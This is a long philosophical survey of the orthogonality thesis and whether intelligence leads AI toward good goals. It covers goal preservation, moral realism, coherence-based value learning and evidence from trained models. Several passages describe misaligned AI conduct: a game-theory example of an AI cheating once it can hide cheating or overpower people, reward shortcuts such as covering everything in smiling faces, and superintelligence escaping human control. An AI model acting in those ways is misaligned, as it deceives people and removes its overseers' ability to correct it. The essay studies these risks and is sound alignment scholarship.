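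Totschnig argues that a general AI would understand that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it, and would therefore adopt only goals that its values supported, whatever goal its makers had given it. He considers this argument about validity "incontrovertible".

This argument has two weaknesses. First, an agent can know that a goal lacks support and still pursue it. People know that they crave sugar because the craving helped their ancestors survive, and they still want cake. Second, any value that supports the goal would itself need support, so the agent must eventually reach something it values for no further reason. That could be paperclips, unless there are values that every rational agent must accept.

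Totschnig concludes that we need not fear a paperclip maximiser, but also that we cannot hope to keep a superintelligence under human control. His argument supports the second conclusion better than the first. An AI whose goals change unpredictably would be hard to control, but its new goals could be as harmful as maximising paperclips.

### How far people count as evidence

People have general intelligence, and they do change their goals. Totschnig mentions someone who gives up a political cause to devote herself to her family, or the other way round. Defenders of goal preservation reply that such people never had a single final goal, and that evolution and society gave them conflicting desires, which prevail at different times. Häggström adds that people often don't know what they want, so they try out different goals until one seems to fit, whereas an AI that kept the goal of making paperclips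 might know what it wants. One of his closest human comparisons to such an AI is a drug addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for heroin.

Dung also replies that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This seems too narrow, because parents who would die for their children don't care for them as a means of getting food. Dung further suggests that people may differ from AI systems. Training might fix an AI's final goals independently of its reasoning, even if people's goals and reasoning are more closely connected.

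The reply about conflicting desires is the most convincing. Someone who loves both meat and animals may give up meat after visiting a slaughterhouse, because one desire gives them a reason to resist the other. An agent with only one final goal has no such reason to resist it. The reply therefore depends on how people build the AI. It fits a system with an explicit utility function, but nobody writes one for a language model. If such a model has goals, they come from its training and may conflict as people's do. That makes human experience a better guide, and it suggests that the model might revise its goals.

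People are good evidence that a general intelligence can change its goals, but much weaker evidence that it has to, or that the new goals will be better. Two people may reflect equally carefully, and one may leave politics for her family while the other does the opposite. Others have thought hard about their lives and joined violent movements.

### Where goals might settle

Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an agent's final goal as a point that may move through the space of possible goals as the agent revises it. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could stop almost anywhere. It might have only one place to stop if every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and follow the same moral truths. The number of stopping places could also be somewhere in between, or the goal might never stop changing.

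Müller and Cannon are right that we can't assume a general intelligence will keep its original goal. Anyone who predicts that it will has to explain why the goal is stable. But Häggström is right that a goal can be stable even if the agent is able to question it, and Müller and Cannon don't show that only good goals are stable. Their objection therefore doesn't remove the risk. They also accept that highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage.

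If there were an intermediate number of stable goals, developers could not give a superintelligence just any goal, but its starting goal would still matter, because it might change into whichever stable goal was nearest. Developers would then have to work out which stable goals were safe and make sure that the AI started with a goal that would change into one of those.

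## Whether knowing moral truths would change what an agent wants

A superintelligence's goals would have only one place to settle if there were moral truths, it discovered them, and knowing them were enough to make it act on them. Häggström raised this as an objection to the orthogonality thesis in 2018. Dung examines the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants (moral realism).
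2. It is possible to know these truths, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).
4. Therefore, a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

This would not quite guarantee people's safety. Dung notes that a moral superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, though people probably ought not to resist in that case. But the argument is meant to rule out a machine that turns everyone into paperclips while knowing that doing so is wrong.

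### How many philosophers accept the premises

Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean and whether any are true, 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. They were more evenly divided on motivation, with about 41% favouring internalism and 45% favouring externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act right without being at all motivated to do it. The survey did not ask about moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths, but Dung says this view plays only a minor role in current debates.

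Philosophers in general are just as divided on motivation. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* reports that 41% of the 1,429 who answered the question favoured internalism and 39% externalism. Internalism may be losing ground. In a comparison of similar departments, its share fell from 35% in 2009 to 30% in 2020, while externalism rose from 30% to 33%. (These shares are lower because they also count people who skipped the question or didn't know the topic well enough.)

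The argument works only if realism and internalism are both true. If the two views were independent, about 27% of metaethicists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung warns that realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower, although the totals alone are consistent with anything from about 7% to 41%.

The two views are hard to combine. If "stealing is wrong" states a fact, then accepting it looks like having an ordinary belief, and on Hume's theory a belief can't motivate anyone without a desire. Philosophers who think moral judgments express attitudes can easily explain why those judgments motivate people, but most of them don't believe in the kind of moral facts that the first premise requires.

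### What internalism says about machines

Internalism has stronger and weaker versions, which the survey question did not distinguish. According to the conditional version, people who judge that they ought to do something are motivated to do it if they meet some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A severely depressed man could therefore judge that he ought to visit a sick friend but feel no motivation to go. A machine might also fail to meet the condition, so this version doesn't guarantee that its moral judgments would motivate it.

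Many internalists also hold that moral motivation is defeasible, meaning that something else can outweigh it. A driver who passes an accident may feel that she ought to stop and still drive on because she is late for a flight. An agent's desire for paperclips could outweigh its moral motivation in the same way.

Dung sets these weaker versions aside and assumes for the sake of argument that moral judgment always motivates. He thinks the argument still fails, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about how moral knowledge will affect a mind.

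The standard test case is the amoralist, someone who understands morality very well and doesn't care about it. An amoralist could be a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives good advice, but has no motivation to follow it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such people exist, but they argue that an amoralist who says "I ought to keep my promise" isn't making a genuine moral judgment. Perhaps the amoralist means only that other people would call keeping the promise right, or has never fully grasped what "ought" means.

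The same applies to machines. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitating. Strong internalism allows this. It implies only that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgment, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting". The view makes motivation a condition of sincere moral judgment, but that doesn't ensure that a machine will have the motivation.

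Dung's reply succeeds because the argument uses "moral knowledge" in two senses. A superintelligence should know moral truths in the sense that it would answer moral questions better than any person, and an amoralist can have that kind of knowledge. Internalism links motivation to sincere moral judgment, which an amoralist by definition lacks. A defender of the argument could insist that a superintelligence must also surpass people at sincere moral judgment, because it surpasses them in virtually all domains. A machine without moral motivation might then not count as a superintelligence, but it could still plan better than any person.

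### Whether intelligence would reveal moral truths

A moral realist can make a better case by appealing to rationality in general. A system able to take over the world would have to master mathematics, and would know that nobody can be both married and a bachelor. It would learn such facts by reasoning, since no instrument can detect them. If reasoning can also reveal moral facts, it would be strange for a superintelligence to miss only those. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, yet many came to believe that the suffering of distant strangers matters, which gives the argument some support.

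Some moral realists argue that a superintelligence built to maximise paperclips would probably give up that goal, though an exception is possible in principle. They expect it to discover moral truths, and they hold that a fully rational agent would act on them. In their view, our ability to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little, because we can also imagine a brilliant scientist who rejects evolution, yet we would expect a much more intelligent reasoner to accept it.

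The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a false moral view need not lead to contradictions or false predictions. Someone who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 will eventually contradict themselves, and someone who is wrong about evolution will make false predictions about fossils. Reasoning can remove the conflicts from a set of moral beliefs, but there may be many sets without conflicts, and which one a reasoner reaches can depend on where it starts. A reasoner that starts by thinking that suffering is bad may end up with a good moral theory, while one that starts by thinking that only paperclips matter may end up with a very consistent theory in which only paperclips matter. A moral realist can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis, because moral truths might exist without every intelligent mind being able to discover them.

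Realists can reply that reasoning sometimes brings new insight and does not just make old beliefs more consistent. People who came to see that slavery was wrong seem to have learned something. But many of them changed their minds after learning what slaves' lives were like, and such facts are most persuasive to people who already care about suffering. The example doesn't show how the same facts would affect a mind that had never cared about suffering.

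Bostrom argues that even if every fully rational agent would understand the moral facts and be moved by them, an agent could still have perfect instrumental rationality while lacking some other faculty that this understanding requires. Similarly, a colour-blind physicist could pick out ripe tomatoes by measuring the light from them, without ever seeing red.

A mind that is very good at everything else could still be ignorant of moral truths, because that ignorance need not make it worse at achieving its goals. A paperclip maximiser that is wrong about whether paperclips are worth making will make just as many. It will need to know what people think is right in order to predict them, but it can learn that without sharing their views, as an anthropologist learns the rules of an unfamiliar religion. Such ignorance is not necessarily likely, though, because a general ability to reason might lead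 the mind to moral truths anyway.

### Indifference to pain on Tuesdays

Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, which is a simpler test of whether reason limits what an agent can ultimately want. The man knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt more than one on Wednesday, that he will be the one who suffers, and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar. Because no mistake explains his preference, Parfit considers the preference itself irrational.

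Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that if final goals can be irrational, making paperclips at the expense of every conscious being may be another irrational goal. If so, a rational superintelligence would not want to do it. Bostrom again answers that the man could still be excellent at planning, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires.

The philosopher Sharon Street examined what such a person's life would be like. Parfit's man cares about Tuesday's pain in the normal way once Tuesday arrives. Street gives the same preferences to a woman called Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to find a way to stop herself. She could hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, but on Tuesday she will remember every detail of the plan and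 try to escape, so it might be easier to pay for the anaesthetic.

Petersen thinks Hortense undermines Bostrom's answer. Bostrom says that intelligent agents have an instrumental reason to preserve their goals, but Hortense seems to change her final goals twice a week. She is therefore bad at pursuing her goals by Bostrom's standard, as well as strange in her choice of them.

But hiring the thugs is an attempt at goal preservation, since on Monday Hortense is trying to make sure that Monday's goals prevail. Her problem is that her goals conflict from one day to the next, and she could end the conflict in two ways. She could start caring about future Tuesdays, as Parfit would advise. Or, if she could edit her own mind as an AI might, she could stop caring about Tuesday's pain on Tuesdays too. The second option is better by her Monday goals, because it saves the cost of the anaesthetic. She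 would then be consistent but no closer to what Parfit considers rational.

Street argues that someone who is consistently indifferent to pain on Tuesdays may not be irrational. She imagines a man called Indy, whose odd evolutionary history makes him as calm about pain as a Buddhist monk every Tuesday. Richard Chappell objects in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Indy seems reasonable only because he doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because he no longer minded the pain.

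Chappell therefore offers Indy a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences. The Tuesday session would make him suffer intensely, and the operators would keep him from becoming calm, perhaps by convincing him that it was Wednesday. The Wednesday session would make him suffer moderately. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit's man.

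This convincingly defends Parfit's view that real indifference to Tuesdays is irrational. Yet an agent could choose the Tuesday session without miscalculating anything, and it could be very good at arranging more sessions on Tuesdays. Bostrom's answer therefore still holds, at least for an agent whose preferences stay the same all week.

### Whether a consistent agent has to be ethical

Hortense's inconsistency makes her a worse planner, so a superintelligence would probably avoid it. Christine Korsgaard, a leading modern defender of a tradition that goes back to Immanuel Kant, argues that consistency is also enough to make an agent ethical. Very roughly, the argument is that an agent who thinks its goals are worth pursuing because it chose them must value the ability to choose goals. It would then be inconsistent to value its own ability to choose but not that of others.

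Allan Gibbard replied to the Kantian argument by imagining a completely consistent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. He can torture someone without contradicting himself, and he can agree that anyone else with his aim should do the same. The argument would apply to him if he thought his aim mattered because he had chosen it, but he might just want suffering to increase. A paperclip maximiser could likewise want more paperclips without caring who chose its goal.

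Petersen considers the Kantian claim highly controversial and doesn't rely on it. He argues instead that consistency would lead to ethics when combined with certain beliefs any superintelligence would have.

### Learning what a goal means

Petersen starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal. An instruction to maximise paperclips leaves open whether a bent piece of wire counts as one, and programmers could not settle every such case in advance. He concludes that an AI with a goal of any complexity would have to learn what its goal was.

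It is not obvious that an AI could learn a new final goal. An AI whose final goal is to make paperclips can learn that mining is a good instrumental goal by checking whether more ore leads to more paperclips. But to learn a new final goal, it would need another standard to judge that goal by, and that standard would be its real final goal. If it changed its final goal without any standard, the change would be arbitrary and would not count as learning.

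Petersen proposes that an agent can make a vague goal more definite by looking for coherence, which means fitting its beliefs and aims together with as little conflict as possible while treating all of them as open to revision. Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, stops hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer, and most readers think he has learned something about what is worth wanting. Even if he wanted happiness all along, "happiness" is so vague that working out what it means is much the same as working out what to want.

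Bostrom has discussed an AI that would learn its goals in a similar way, based on a proposal by Daniel Dewey. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, explains that the AI would consider many possible utility functions Uᵢ and estimate the probability that each was the right one. It would then value a possible world w by the weighted average:

Û(w) = Σ Uᵢ(w) × P(Uᵢ is right | w), summed over all the candidates i.

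Suppose an agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible gives an 80% probability to the view that a paperclip must be able to hold paper and 20% to the view that any suitably bent wire counts. It can make either 1,000 clips that are too small to use or 300 ordinary ones. The tiny clips have an expected value of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, while the ordinary ones are worth 300 on both views, so it makes the ordinary ones. It would switch if the probability that any suitably bent wire counts rose above 30%. Learning more about what its goal means can therefore change what the agent does.

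The estimates still need a test for which utility function is right, such as "what the designers intended". Petersen acknowledges that it is a mystery how to specify this test in detail. He also notes that the method would take far too much computing power.

### From coherence to ethics

Petersen then argues that an AI looking for a coherent goal would come to share the goals of people in general:

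- To avoid Hortense's problem, the AI has to make plans that its future selves will carry out.
- Software can copy itself, exchange memories and change its own design. The AI will see no sharp line between its future self and a separate descendant that has the same goal.
- The same connection runs backwards, from the AI to the people who designed it. To learn its goal, it should ask what they wanted, which was presumably useful paperclips and a world with people in it to use them.
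- Even if its designer was a mad scientist, her goals also grew out of other people's, again without a sharp line. The AI should therefore take everyone's goals into account.
- These goals conflict, so the AI has to find the most coherent way of combining them. Doing this impartially is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

The second step draws on Parfit's work on personal identity. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought the distinction between one individual and another was "real and fundamental". Someone who saves for old age will benefit later, whereas someone who gives money to a stranger will not. Parfit argued that the distinction is less deep than it seems. That is hard to accept about people, who have separate bodies, but easier to accept about a program that can run as two copies and later merge them.

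The step from descendants to designers is much weaker. An agent has good reason to make sure its successors share its goals, because they can carry them out, but this gives it no reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. A woman whose parents raised her to run the family farm may understand exactly what they wanted and still become a dentist. Petersen could reply that she already has goals of her own, while the AI is still finding out what its goal is. This is a good reply if the AI is trying to learn what its designers meant, but if it is trying to learn what will increase its reward signal, their intentions are only one clue among many.

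The absence of sharp lines is also not enough to establish Petersen's conclusion. There is no sharp line between day and night, but noon is still very different from midnight. Similarly, an AI could care fully about its exact copies, a little about programs that shared some of its goals, and not at all about people.

Gibbard's Caligula illustrates the same problem. If he were a program, he could cooperate perfectly with his copies and agree with them about whom to torture next. He could also learn everything about his victims' goals and use that knowledge to hurt them more. He would become ethical only if coherence required him to share their goals, and Petersen has trouble showing that it does.

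Petersen himself points out another exception, a goal simple enough that the AI doesn't have to learn it. Engineers might define a paperclip by its exact alloy, shape and size, and tell the AI to make as many as possible. He is inclined to doubt that a superintelligence could have such a simple goal, because what a goal is may depend partly on the range of ways to achieve it. But chess suggests otherwise, at least on a small scale. The rules define checkmate in a sentence or two, and AlphaZero became superhuman at pursuing it. Petersen accepts that if a simple goal could be enough for superintelligence, people "would still be in serious trouble".

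He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. That may be too high, given the problems with the backward step. Even an argument made of plausible steps can have a low probability overall. If five independent steps each had an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be 33%.

By 2020, Petersen called the comfort offered by his earlier paper "pretty cold". In *Machines learning values*, he says that no agent can pursue coherence for its own sake, because it needs some aims to make coherent. He suggests giving an AI many simple rewards at once, for signs of happiness such as smiles, laughter, contented sighs and freedom from coercion. An AI rewarded for only one of these might find a shortcut, such as covering everything in tiny smiling faces. Having many rewards might force it to work out that the signs usually have a common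 cause, human happiness, and to pursue that instead.

This proposal faces what Petersen calls the "recipe problem", which is that nobody knows which simple rewards, in what proportions, would combine into a good final goal. With a superintelligence, there could be no chance to correct even one mistake. An AI that can revise its goals might also drift towards ones that are easy to achieve. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, which adjusts beliefs to fit desires.

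Making values more coherent can still improve them if they are roughly right to begin with. An AI that started with an aversion to violence and several other decent aims might work out when violence is justified, perhaps better than people can. The same reasoning could make an AI that started with Caligula's aims more consistently cruel.

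## Whether the way minds are formed ties their values to their abilities

An AI's starting aims and abilities both come from the way people train it. If the training that produces great ability also tends to produce good aims, the practical version of the orthogonality thesis is false, even if a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible.

### Three routes to benevolence

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which greater intelligence might lead an AI to treat people well:

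- It might cooperate with people because cooperation helps it get what it wants.
- It might acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, which would still guide it when kindness didn't pay.
- It might come to value human welfare for its own sake.

They argue that each of these is either insufficient or unlikely unless developers deliberately design the AI for it.

An AI that cooperates because it benefits may stop when it no longer does. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Lincoln Cannon, 2010) reports Fox's explanation that this kind of benevolence depends on other people's power to monitor, punish and reward. Suppose an AI and a town trade repeatedly, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs: 3 points each if both are honest, 1 each if both cheat, and 5 for cheating an honest partner. After each round there is a probability p of another, and once the AI cheats, the town will never be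 honest again. The AI can then expect 3/(1 − p) points from honesty and 5 + p/(1 − p) from cheating, so honesty is better whenever p is above one half.

Suppose the AI can hide its cheating, or is so powerful that the town has to keep trading on its terms. Cheating then earns 5 points in every round, which beats 3 whatever p is. A more intelligent AI would understand the value of cooperation better, but it would also be more likely to be able to do without it.

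A lasting disposition to be kind could survive this change in power. For example, the AI that visibly rewrote its goals so that Alice would trust its promise would still want to keep that promise after she could no longer enforce it. But it had a reason to rewrite its goals only because it needed Alice's help and she could see them. An AI that never needed people's trust would have to acquire the disposition in some other way.

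### Learning ethics along with everything else

Railton (2020) argues in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that people acquire such dispositions in the course of learning about the world. An infant can't check whether her eyes and memory are reliable without using them, so she has to trust them first and correct that trust later. She has to trust other people first too, because if she relied on nobody until they had proved themselves, she would never have the experiences that show whom to rely on. Cooperation accompanies this early trust. By their second year, toddlers will try to help a stranger struggling with a task, without any reward, and will share what they earn in a joint task.

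To predict people, the infant also has to represent their wants and beliefs, which may differ from her own. Ethical judgment draws on the same ability, because it depends on how an action affects others and whether any harm was intentional. By the age of three or four, children will resist an adult's rule they think is harmful or unfair, so they are not just repeating what adults taught them.

Railton found informal evidence of this link by polling students in his ethics lectures. In one imaginary case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. You can wave them aside, but another man will see you wave, step onto the track and die. Between 70% and 90% of the students said you should wave. In a second case, you can save the five only by beckoning a large man onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley. Between 60% and 70% said you shouldn't beckon him, although one person would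 still die instead of five. Most also said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but not for waving. Railton suggests that the students judged each action partly by imagining what sort of person would take it, which is a way of predicting how that person will behave in future.

If ethical sensitivity is part of general intelligence, removing it should damage other abilities too. As evidence, Railton points to psychopaths, who tend to have trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. They therefore find it hard to stick to long-term plans.

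The evidence from psychopaths also fits the explanation that whatever goes wrong in psychopathy harms self-control and concern for others separately. In the same way, a stroke can take away both a person's speech and the use of their right hand, because nearby parts of the brain control them, but talking doesn't require a right hand. A machine with excellent self-control might have no concern for anyone. Predicting people well requires an AI to detect that someone is frightened, but as the amoralist shows, detecting fear is different from caring about it.

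Railton mentions an exception: people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. He replies that exploiting a community is easier than building one that is good at gaining knowledge. No known human community consists mostly of such people. Self-driving cars, similarly, would learn to drive more safely if they shared their data than if each used its own data to get ahead of the rest.

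This is a good point about groups, but a group can be generous to its members and ruthless to everyone else. A fleet of cars could share all its data and still force other drivers off the road. An AI can also benefit from human cooperation without taking part in it, because people have written down much of what they learned together.

Railton suggests giving AI systems curiosity and a default willingness to trust and cooperate, and letting them learn ethics by working with people. He does not claim that intelligence alone would make them ethical, but he expects superintelligent machines to see that people are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder". Whether people would be more valuable as partners depends on what they could still offer the machines.

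If Railton is right, his argument counts against the practical version for systems that developers bring up in this way. It would also count against the strong form if a system without ethical sensitivity were a worse learner. It doesn't count against the possibility version, because the intelligent Machiavellian combines ability with bad aims.

### Values as a guide to what matters

Francis Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence cannot work without values to guide it. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. No computer could examine them all, and real life offers far more possibilities than chess. AI researchers call one form of this the frame problem. A mind has to ignore almost everything, and Heylighen thinks its values determine what it notices. In animals, values and intelligence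 evolved together. A berry's bitter taste is unpleasant, which is a value, and it also amounts to a prediction that the berry is poisonous.

On this view, a machine that cared only about paperclips could not figure out how to pursue its goal. To remove every obstacle to production, it would have to consider an endless list that includes hurricanes, rust, termites, tree roots and software bugs. It would also have to work out how its solutions affected one another. For example, replacing wood with metal stops termites but allows rust. If this argument succeeded, it would count against the possibility version as well as the practical one, because no highly intelligent agent could have such a goal.

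But chess also provides the best reply. AlphaZero learned to estimate which positions tend to lead to a win, and it searched only the promising sequences instead of all of them. Values did guide its attention, as Heylighen says they must, but they all came from the single goal of winning. Human players also learn that a queen is worth about nine pawns, yet a good player will still give up the queen to force checkmate. In the same way, a paperclip maximiser could learn to watch the price of steel and ignore poetry because doing so helps it make more paperclips.

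AlphaZero does not prove that such a machine would succeed, because the world is much more complicated than a chessboard. But an agent with the goal of curing diseases would face complications at least as great. In a complicated world, the frame problem rules out a perfect maximiser of any goal, good or bad.

Heylighen makes a separate argument about language models, which concerns only the practical version. People express their values as well as their knowledge in the text used for training, so a model that learns to predict the text absorbs both. When asked to complete "Killing innocent people is", it will give a much higher probability to "evil" than to "a type of motor sport". Heylighen says that a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible will not suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

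This is a reasonable explanation of why ordinary requests often get decent answers, though only measurements on real models can show how far it holds. Human writing also includes propaganda, instructions for fraud and the speeches of fictional villains, and a good predictor must be able to continue those too. More importantly, the connection comes from the choice of text and the feedback developers add, so a model trained with different text and feedback could learn different values. Heylighen accepts something close to this when he says current AI has only "acquired preferences", taken from its designers and users, and lacks the inherent values of a living thing.

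He also argues that people need not fear AI seeking power, because an AI could reason like a human without wanting power like one. That may be right, but it is the orthogonality thesis applied to ambition, and the same argument makes it hard to see why the ability to reason would bring kindness.

### Goals that change with an agent's concepts

Learning can also change what a goal means, as when a paperclip maximiser has to decide whether bent wire counts as a paperclip. Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, makes this part of a general alternative to the orthogonality thesis. Taylor thinks goals are "oblique" to intelligence, so greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without bringing all agents to the same ones. If goals were orthogonal to intelligence, becoming more intelligent would leave them unchanged, and if they were "diagonal", the goals of all agents would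 converge as intelligence increased.

The main reason is that an agent has to state its goals in terms of what it thinks exists. Suppose someone builds a machine to save as many kinds of plant as possible, and at first it sorts plants by shape. It can save only one of two marshes. It counts 12 kinds in the first and 9 in the second, so it chooses the first. Then it learns about genes and sorts the plants by ancestry instead. It finds that several plants that looked different are the same species, and that several that looked alike are different species. It now counts 7 kinds in the first marsh and 10 in the second, so it switches to the second.

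The machine's goal is still to save as many kinds of plants as possible, but its definition of a kind has changed. The goal therefore depends partly on what the machine knows. That knowledge doesn't fully determine the goal, because another machine with the same information might group plants by whether they can interbreed, and get different totals.

One could reply that the machine can keep its old goal by translating it. If T turns a description of the world in new terms into one in old terms, the machine can define

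U_new(s) = U_old(T(s))

for every state of the world s. This works for the marshes, because a machine that knows about genes can still count shapes. It works less well when the old terms don't fit the new theory. An agent that wants two lamps, one on Earth and one on Mars, to light up at exactly the same moment will learn from the theory of relativity that observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether they did. It then has to choose whose clock to use, and its old goal doesn't say. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for such translations.

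Taylor's second argument is about consistency. Imagine an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap to something it prefers. After three swaps it has the fruit it started with and is three cents poorer. A more intelligent agent would probably notice this and change its preferences, so intelligence affects what it wants. But reversing any one of the three preferences would solve the problem, and each choice gives the agent a different favourite fruit.

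A third argument, which Taylor considers weaker, is that an agent's beliefs cannot be separated from its values by looking at its behaviour alone. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 1/2 chance of rain and must decide whether to cover a crop. Covering it is worth 6 if it rains and 2 if it doesn't, while leaving it uncovered is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. A second farmer thinks the chance of rain is 2/3 but values every outcome in the rain half as much. Every plan is worth two thirds as much to the second farmer as to the first, so they always make the same choice, and here both leave the crop uncovered. Taylor infers that if intelligence changes beliefs, it probably changes values too.

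However, their forecasts can distinguish the two farmers. If it rains half the time, the second farmer's forecasts have an average log loss of 1.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for the first farmer's. Evidence will correct that mistake, but it gives neither farmer a reason to care more or less about wet weather.

The most important argument for the practical version is that a mind can more easily have goals that use concepts it already needs. Taylor takes the strong form to imply that the shortest program for an agent is about as long as the programs for its intelligence and its goal combined. But the program can be shorter if the goal reuses concepts from the agent's intelligence. For example, if an AI needs a 10,000-bit definition of suffering to predict people, it might need only 20 more bits to have the goal of reducing suffering, whereas an AI without that definition would need 10,020.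 If shorter programs are more likely, as they are under Solomonoff's prior, then AI systems that learn about people are more likely to have goals that concern people.

That would connect what an AI knows to what it wants, but the AI would not have to want good things. A goal of increasing suffering takes about as many bits to specify as a goal of reducing it. Changes in an agent's concepts also have no inherent tendency to favor human welfare, so obliqueness does not fit any of Fox and Shulman's three routes. Taylor agrees that obliqueness does not imply that superintelligences would be morally good. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai adds that alignment seems as important as ever as long as superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those match what people's values are or should be.

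Taylor's arguments therefore count mainly against the strong form, and against any forecast that treats intelligence and goals as unrelated. Taylor suggests they might also count against the possibility version, if some goals make no sense in a realistic picture of the world. This would rule out goals about things that don't exist, but probably not goals about paperclips. A superintelligence might describe the world in terms no person could follow, but it would still need to recognise paperclips to predict what people will buy.

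### What education does to people

The best evidence that understanding can lead someone to value others for their own sake comes from human history. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care about nothing but paperclips, just as a few brilliant people care mainly about heroin. But he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence from good goals that far. He disputes the practical version of the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and goals as independent, and says he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

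Aaronson argues that anyone who accepts the practical version must think education makes people more effective but not better. They should therefore want education for people who share their values and ignorance for everyone else. But he thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, by widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery and emancipate women.

One of his readers points out a way around this dilemma. Education might improve most people because of how human brains work, but not improve every possible mind. Similarly, someone who had only fertilised wheat fields might wrongly conclude that fertiliser produces wheat.

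It is also uncertain how much of this moral progress came from a growing concern for others. A society's *moral circle* is the set of beings whose interests it takes into account. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* argues that this circle has grown mostly because of practical advantages and disadvantages, with only a modest contribution from principled altruism. If so, much of the progress was cooperation that benefited those who cooperated, and people's place in a superintelligence's moral circle might depend on how difficult they were to deal with. The paper probably understates the role of principle, since Britain gave up a profitable slave trade and then used its navy for decades against other countries' slave ships.

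Aaronson's other example is the Second World War, which he calls a test of the orthogonality thesis on the scale of a civilisation. He describes most Nazi scientists as second-rate and resentful of colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert, who despised Hitler's ideas. The Allies attracted better scientists, partly because they were the more moral side, and won.

The war is a poor test of Aaronson's view because too many other causes were involved. Many of the scientists he lists on the Allied side were Jewish, so they had good reason to oppose Hitler whatever their ethics. Another reader notes that the Soviet army did most of the fighting against Germany, on behalf of a dictator who purged intellectuals. A third mentions Fritz Haber, a great chemist who developed poison gas for Germany in the First World War. Planck and Hilbert are better evidence for it because they were not Jewish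 and had less to fear from the Nazis, but two people are too few to establish a general rule.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky raises a deeper objection. All of this evidence comes from humans, who share most of their emotions and desires, reflect on themselves in similar ways and, more recently, have much of their culture in common. A different kind of mind might also reflect on its goals and revise them, but settle on different ones. Bostrom makes a similar point by comparing the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem about as different as two personalities can be, but their brains would have looked nearly identical, and the two are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

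*Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains how a shared starting point could matter by distinguishing what an agent wants from what it wants to want. A short-tempered father may wish he were more patient, and learning about himself can help him change. An AI might also want different desires, but there is no particular reason it would want kinder ones.

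Aaronson replies that his claim is only about the minds people are likely to design, and that nobody can learn much about future AI just by thinking about it, with or without human examples. He expects future systems to resemble GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, and to learn about the world and about what they should do "as part of the same package". The objection that the evidence comes from one species applies less to such systems than to a completely alien mind, because they learn from human writing. They may pick up some of the human concerns that education builds on, along with human cruelty and prejudice.

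## What trained AI models show about ability and values

Aaronson expects AI systems to learn about the world and about right conduct together. Language models allow a partial test of this, because developers have built many of them with very different levels of ability. Researchers have measured what models know about ethics, what they say they prefer, and what they do. These three can differ, as they can in people. A tax evader, for example, may know the tax code and tell a pollster that everyone should pay.

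Most of the evidence bears on the practical version of the orthogonality thesis, which is about the systems people build. This evidence is hard to interpret because developers train models for good conduct as well as ability. For example, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built a set of realistic situations from health, science and education to train traits such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). If newer models are both more capable and better behaved, that may be because their developers worked on both, rather than because greater ability led to better conduct.

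### What models know about ethics

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety tests follow general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single ability score based on its results on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. This score captured about 71% of the variation between the models' results. They then ranked the models by ability and by their score on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if the order is the same and −100% if it is reversed.

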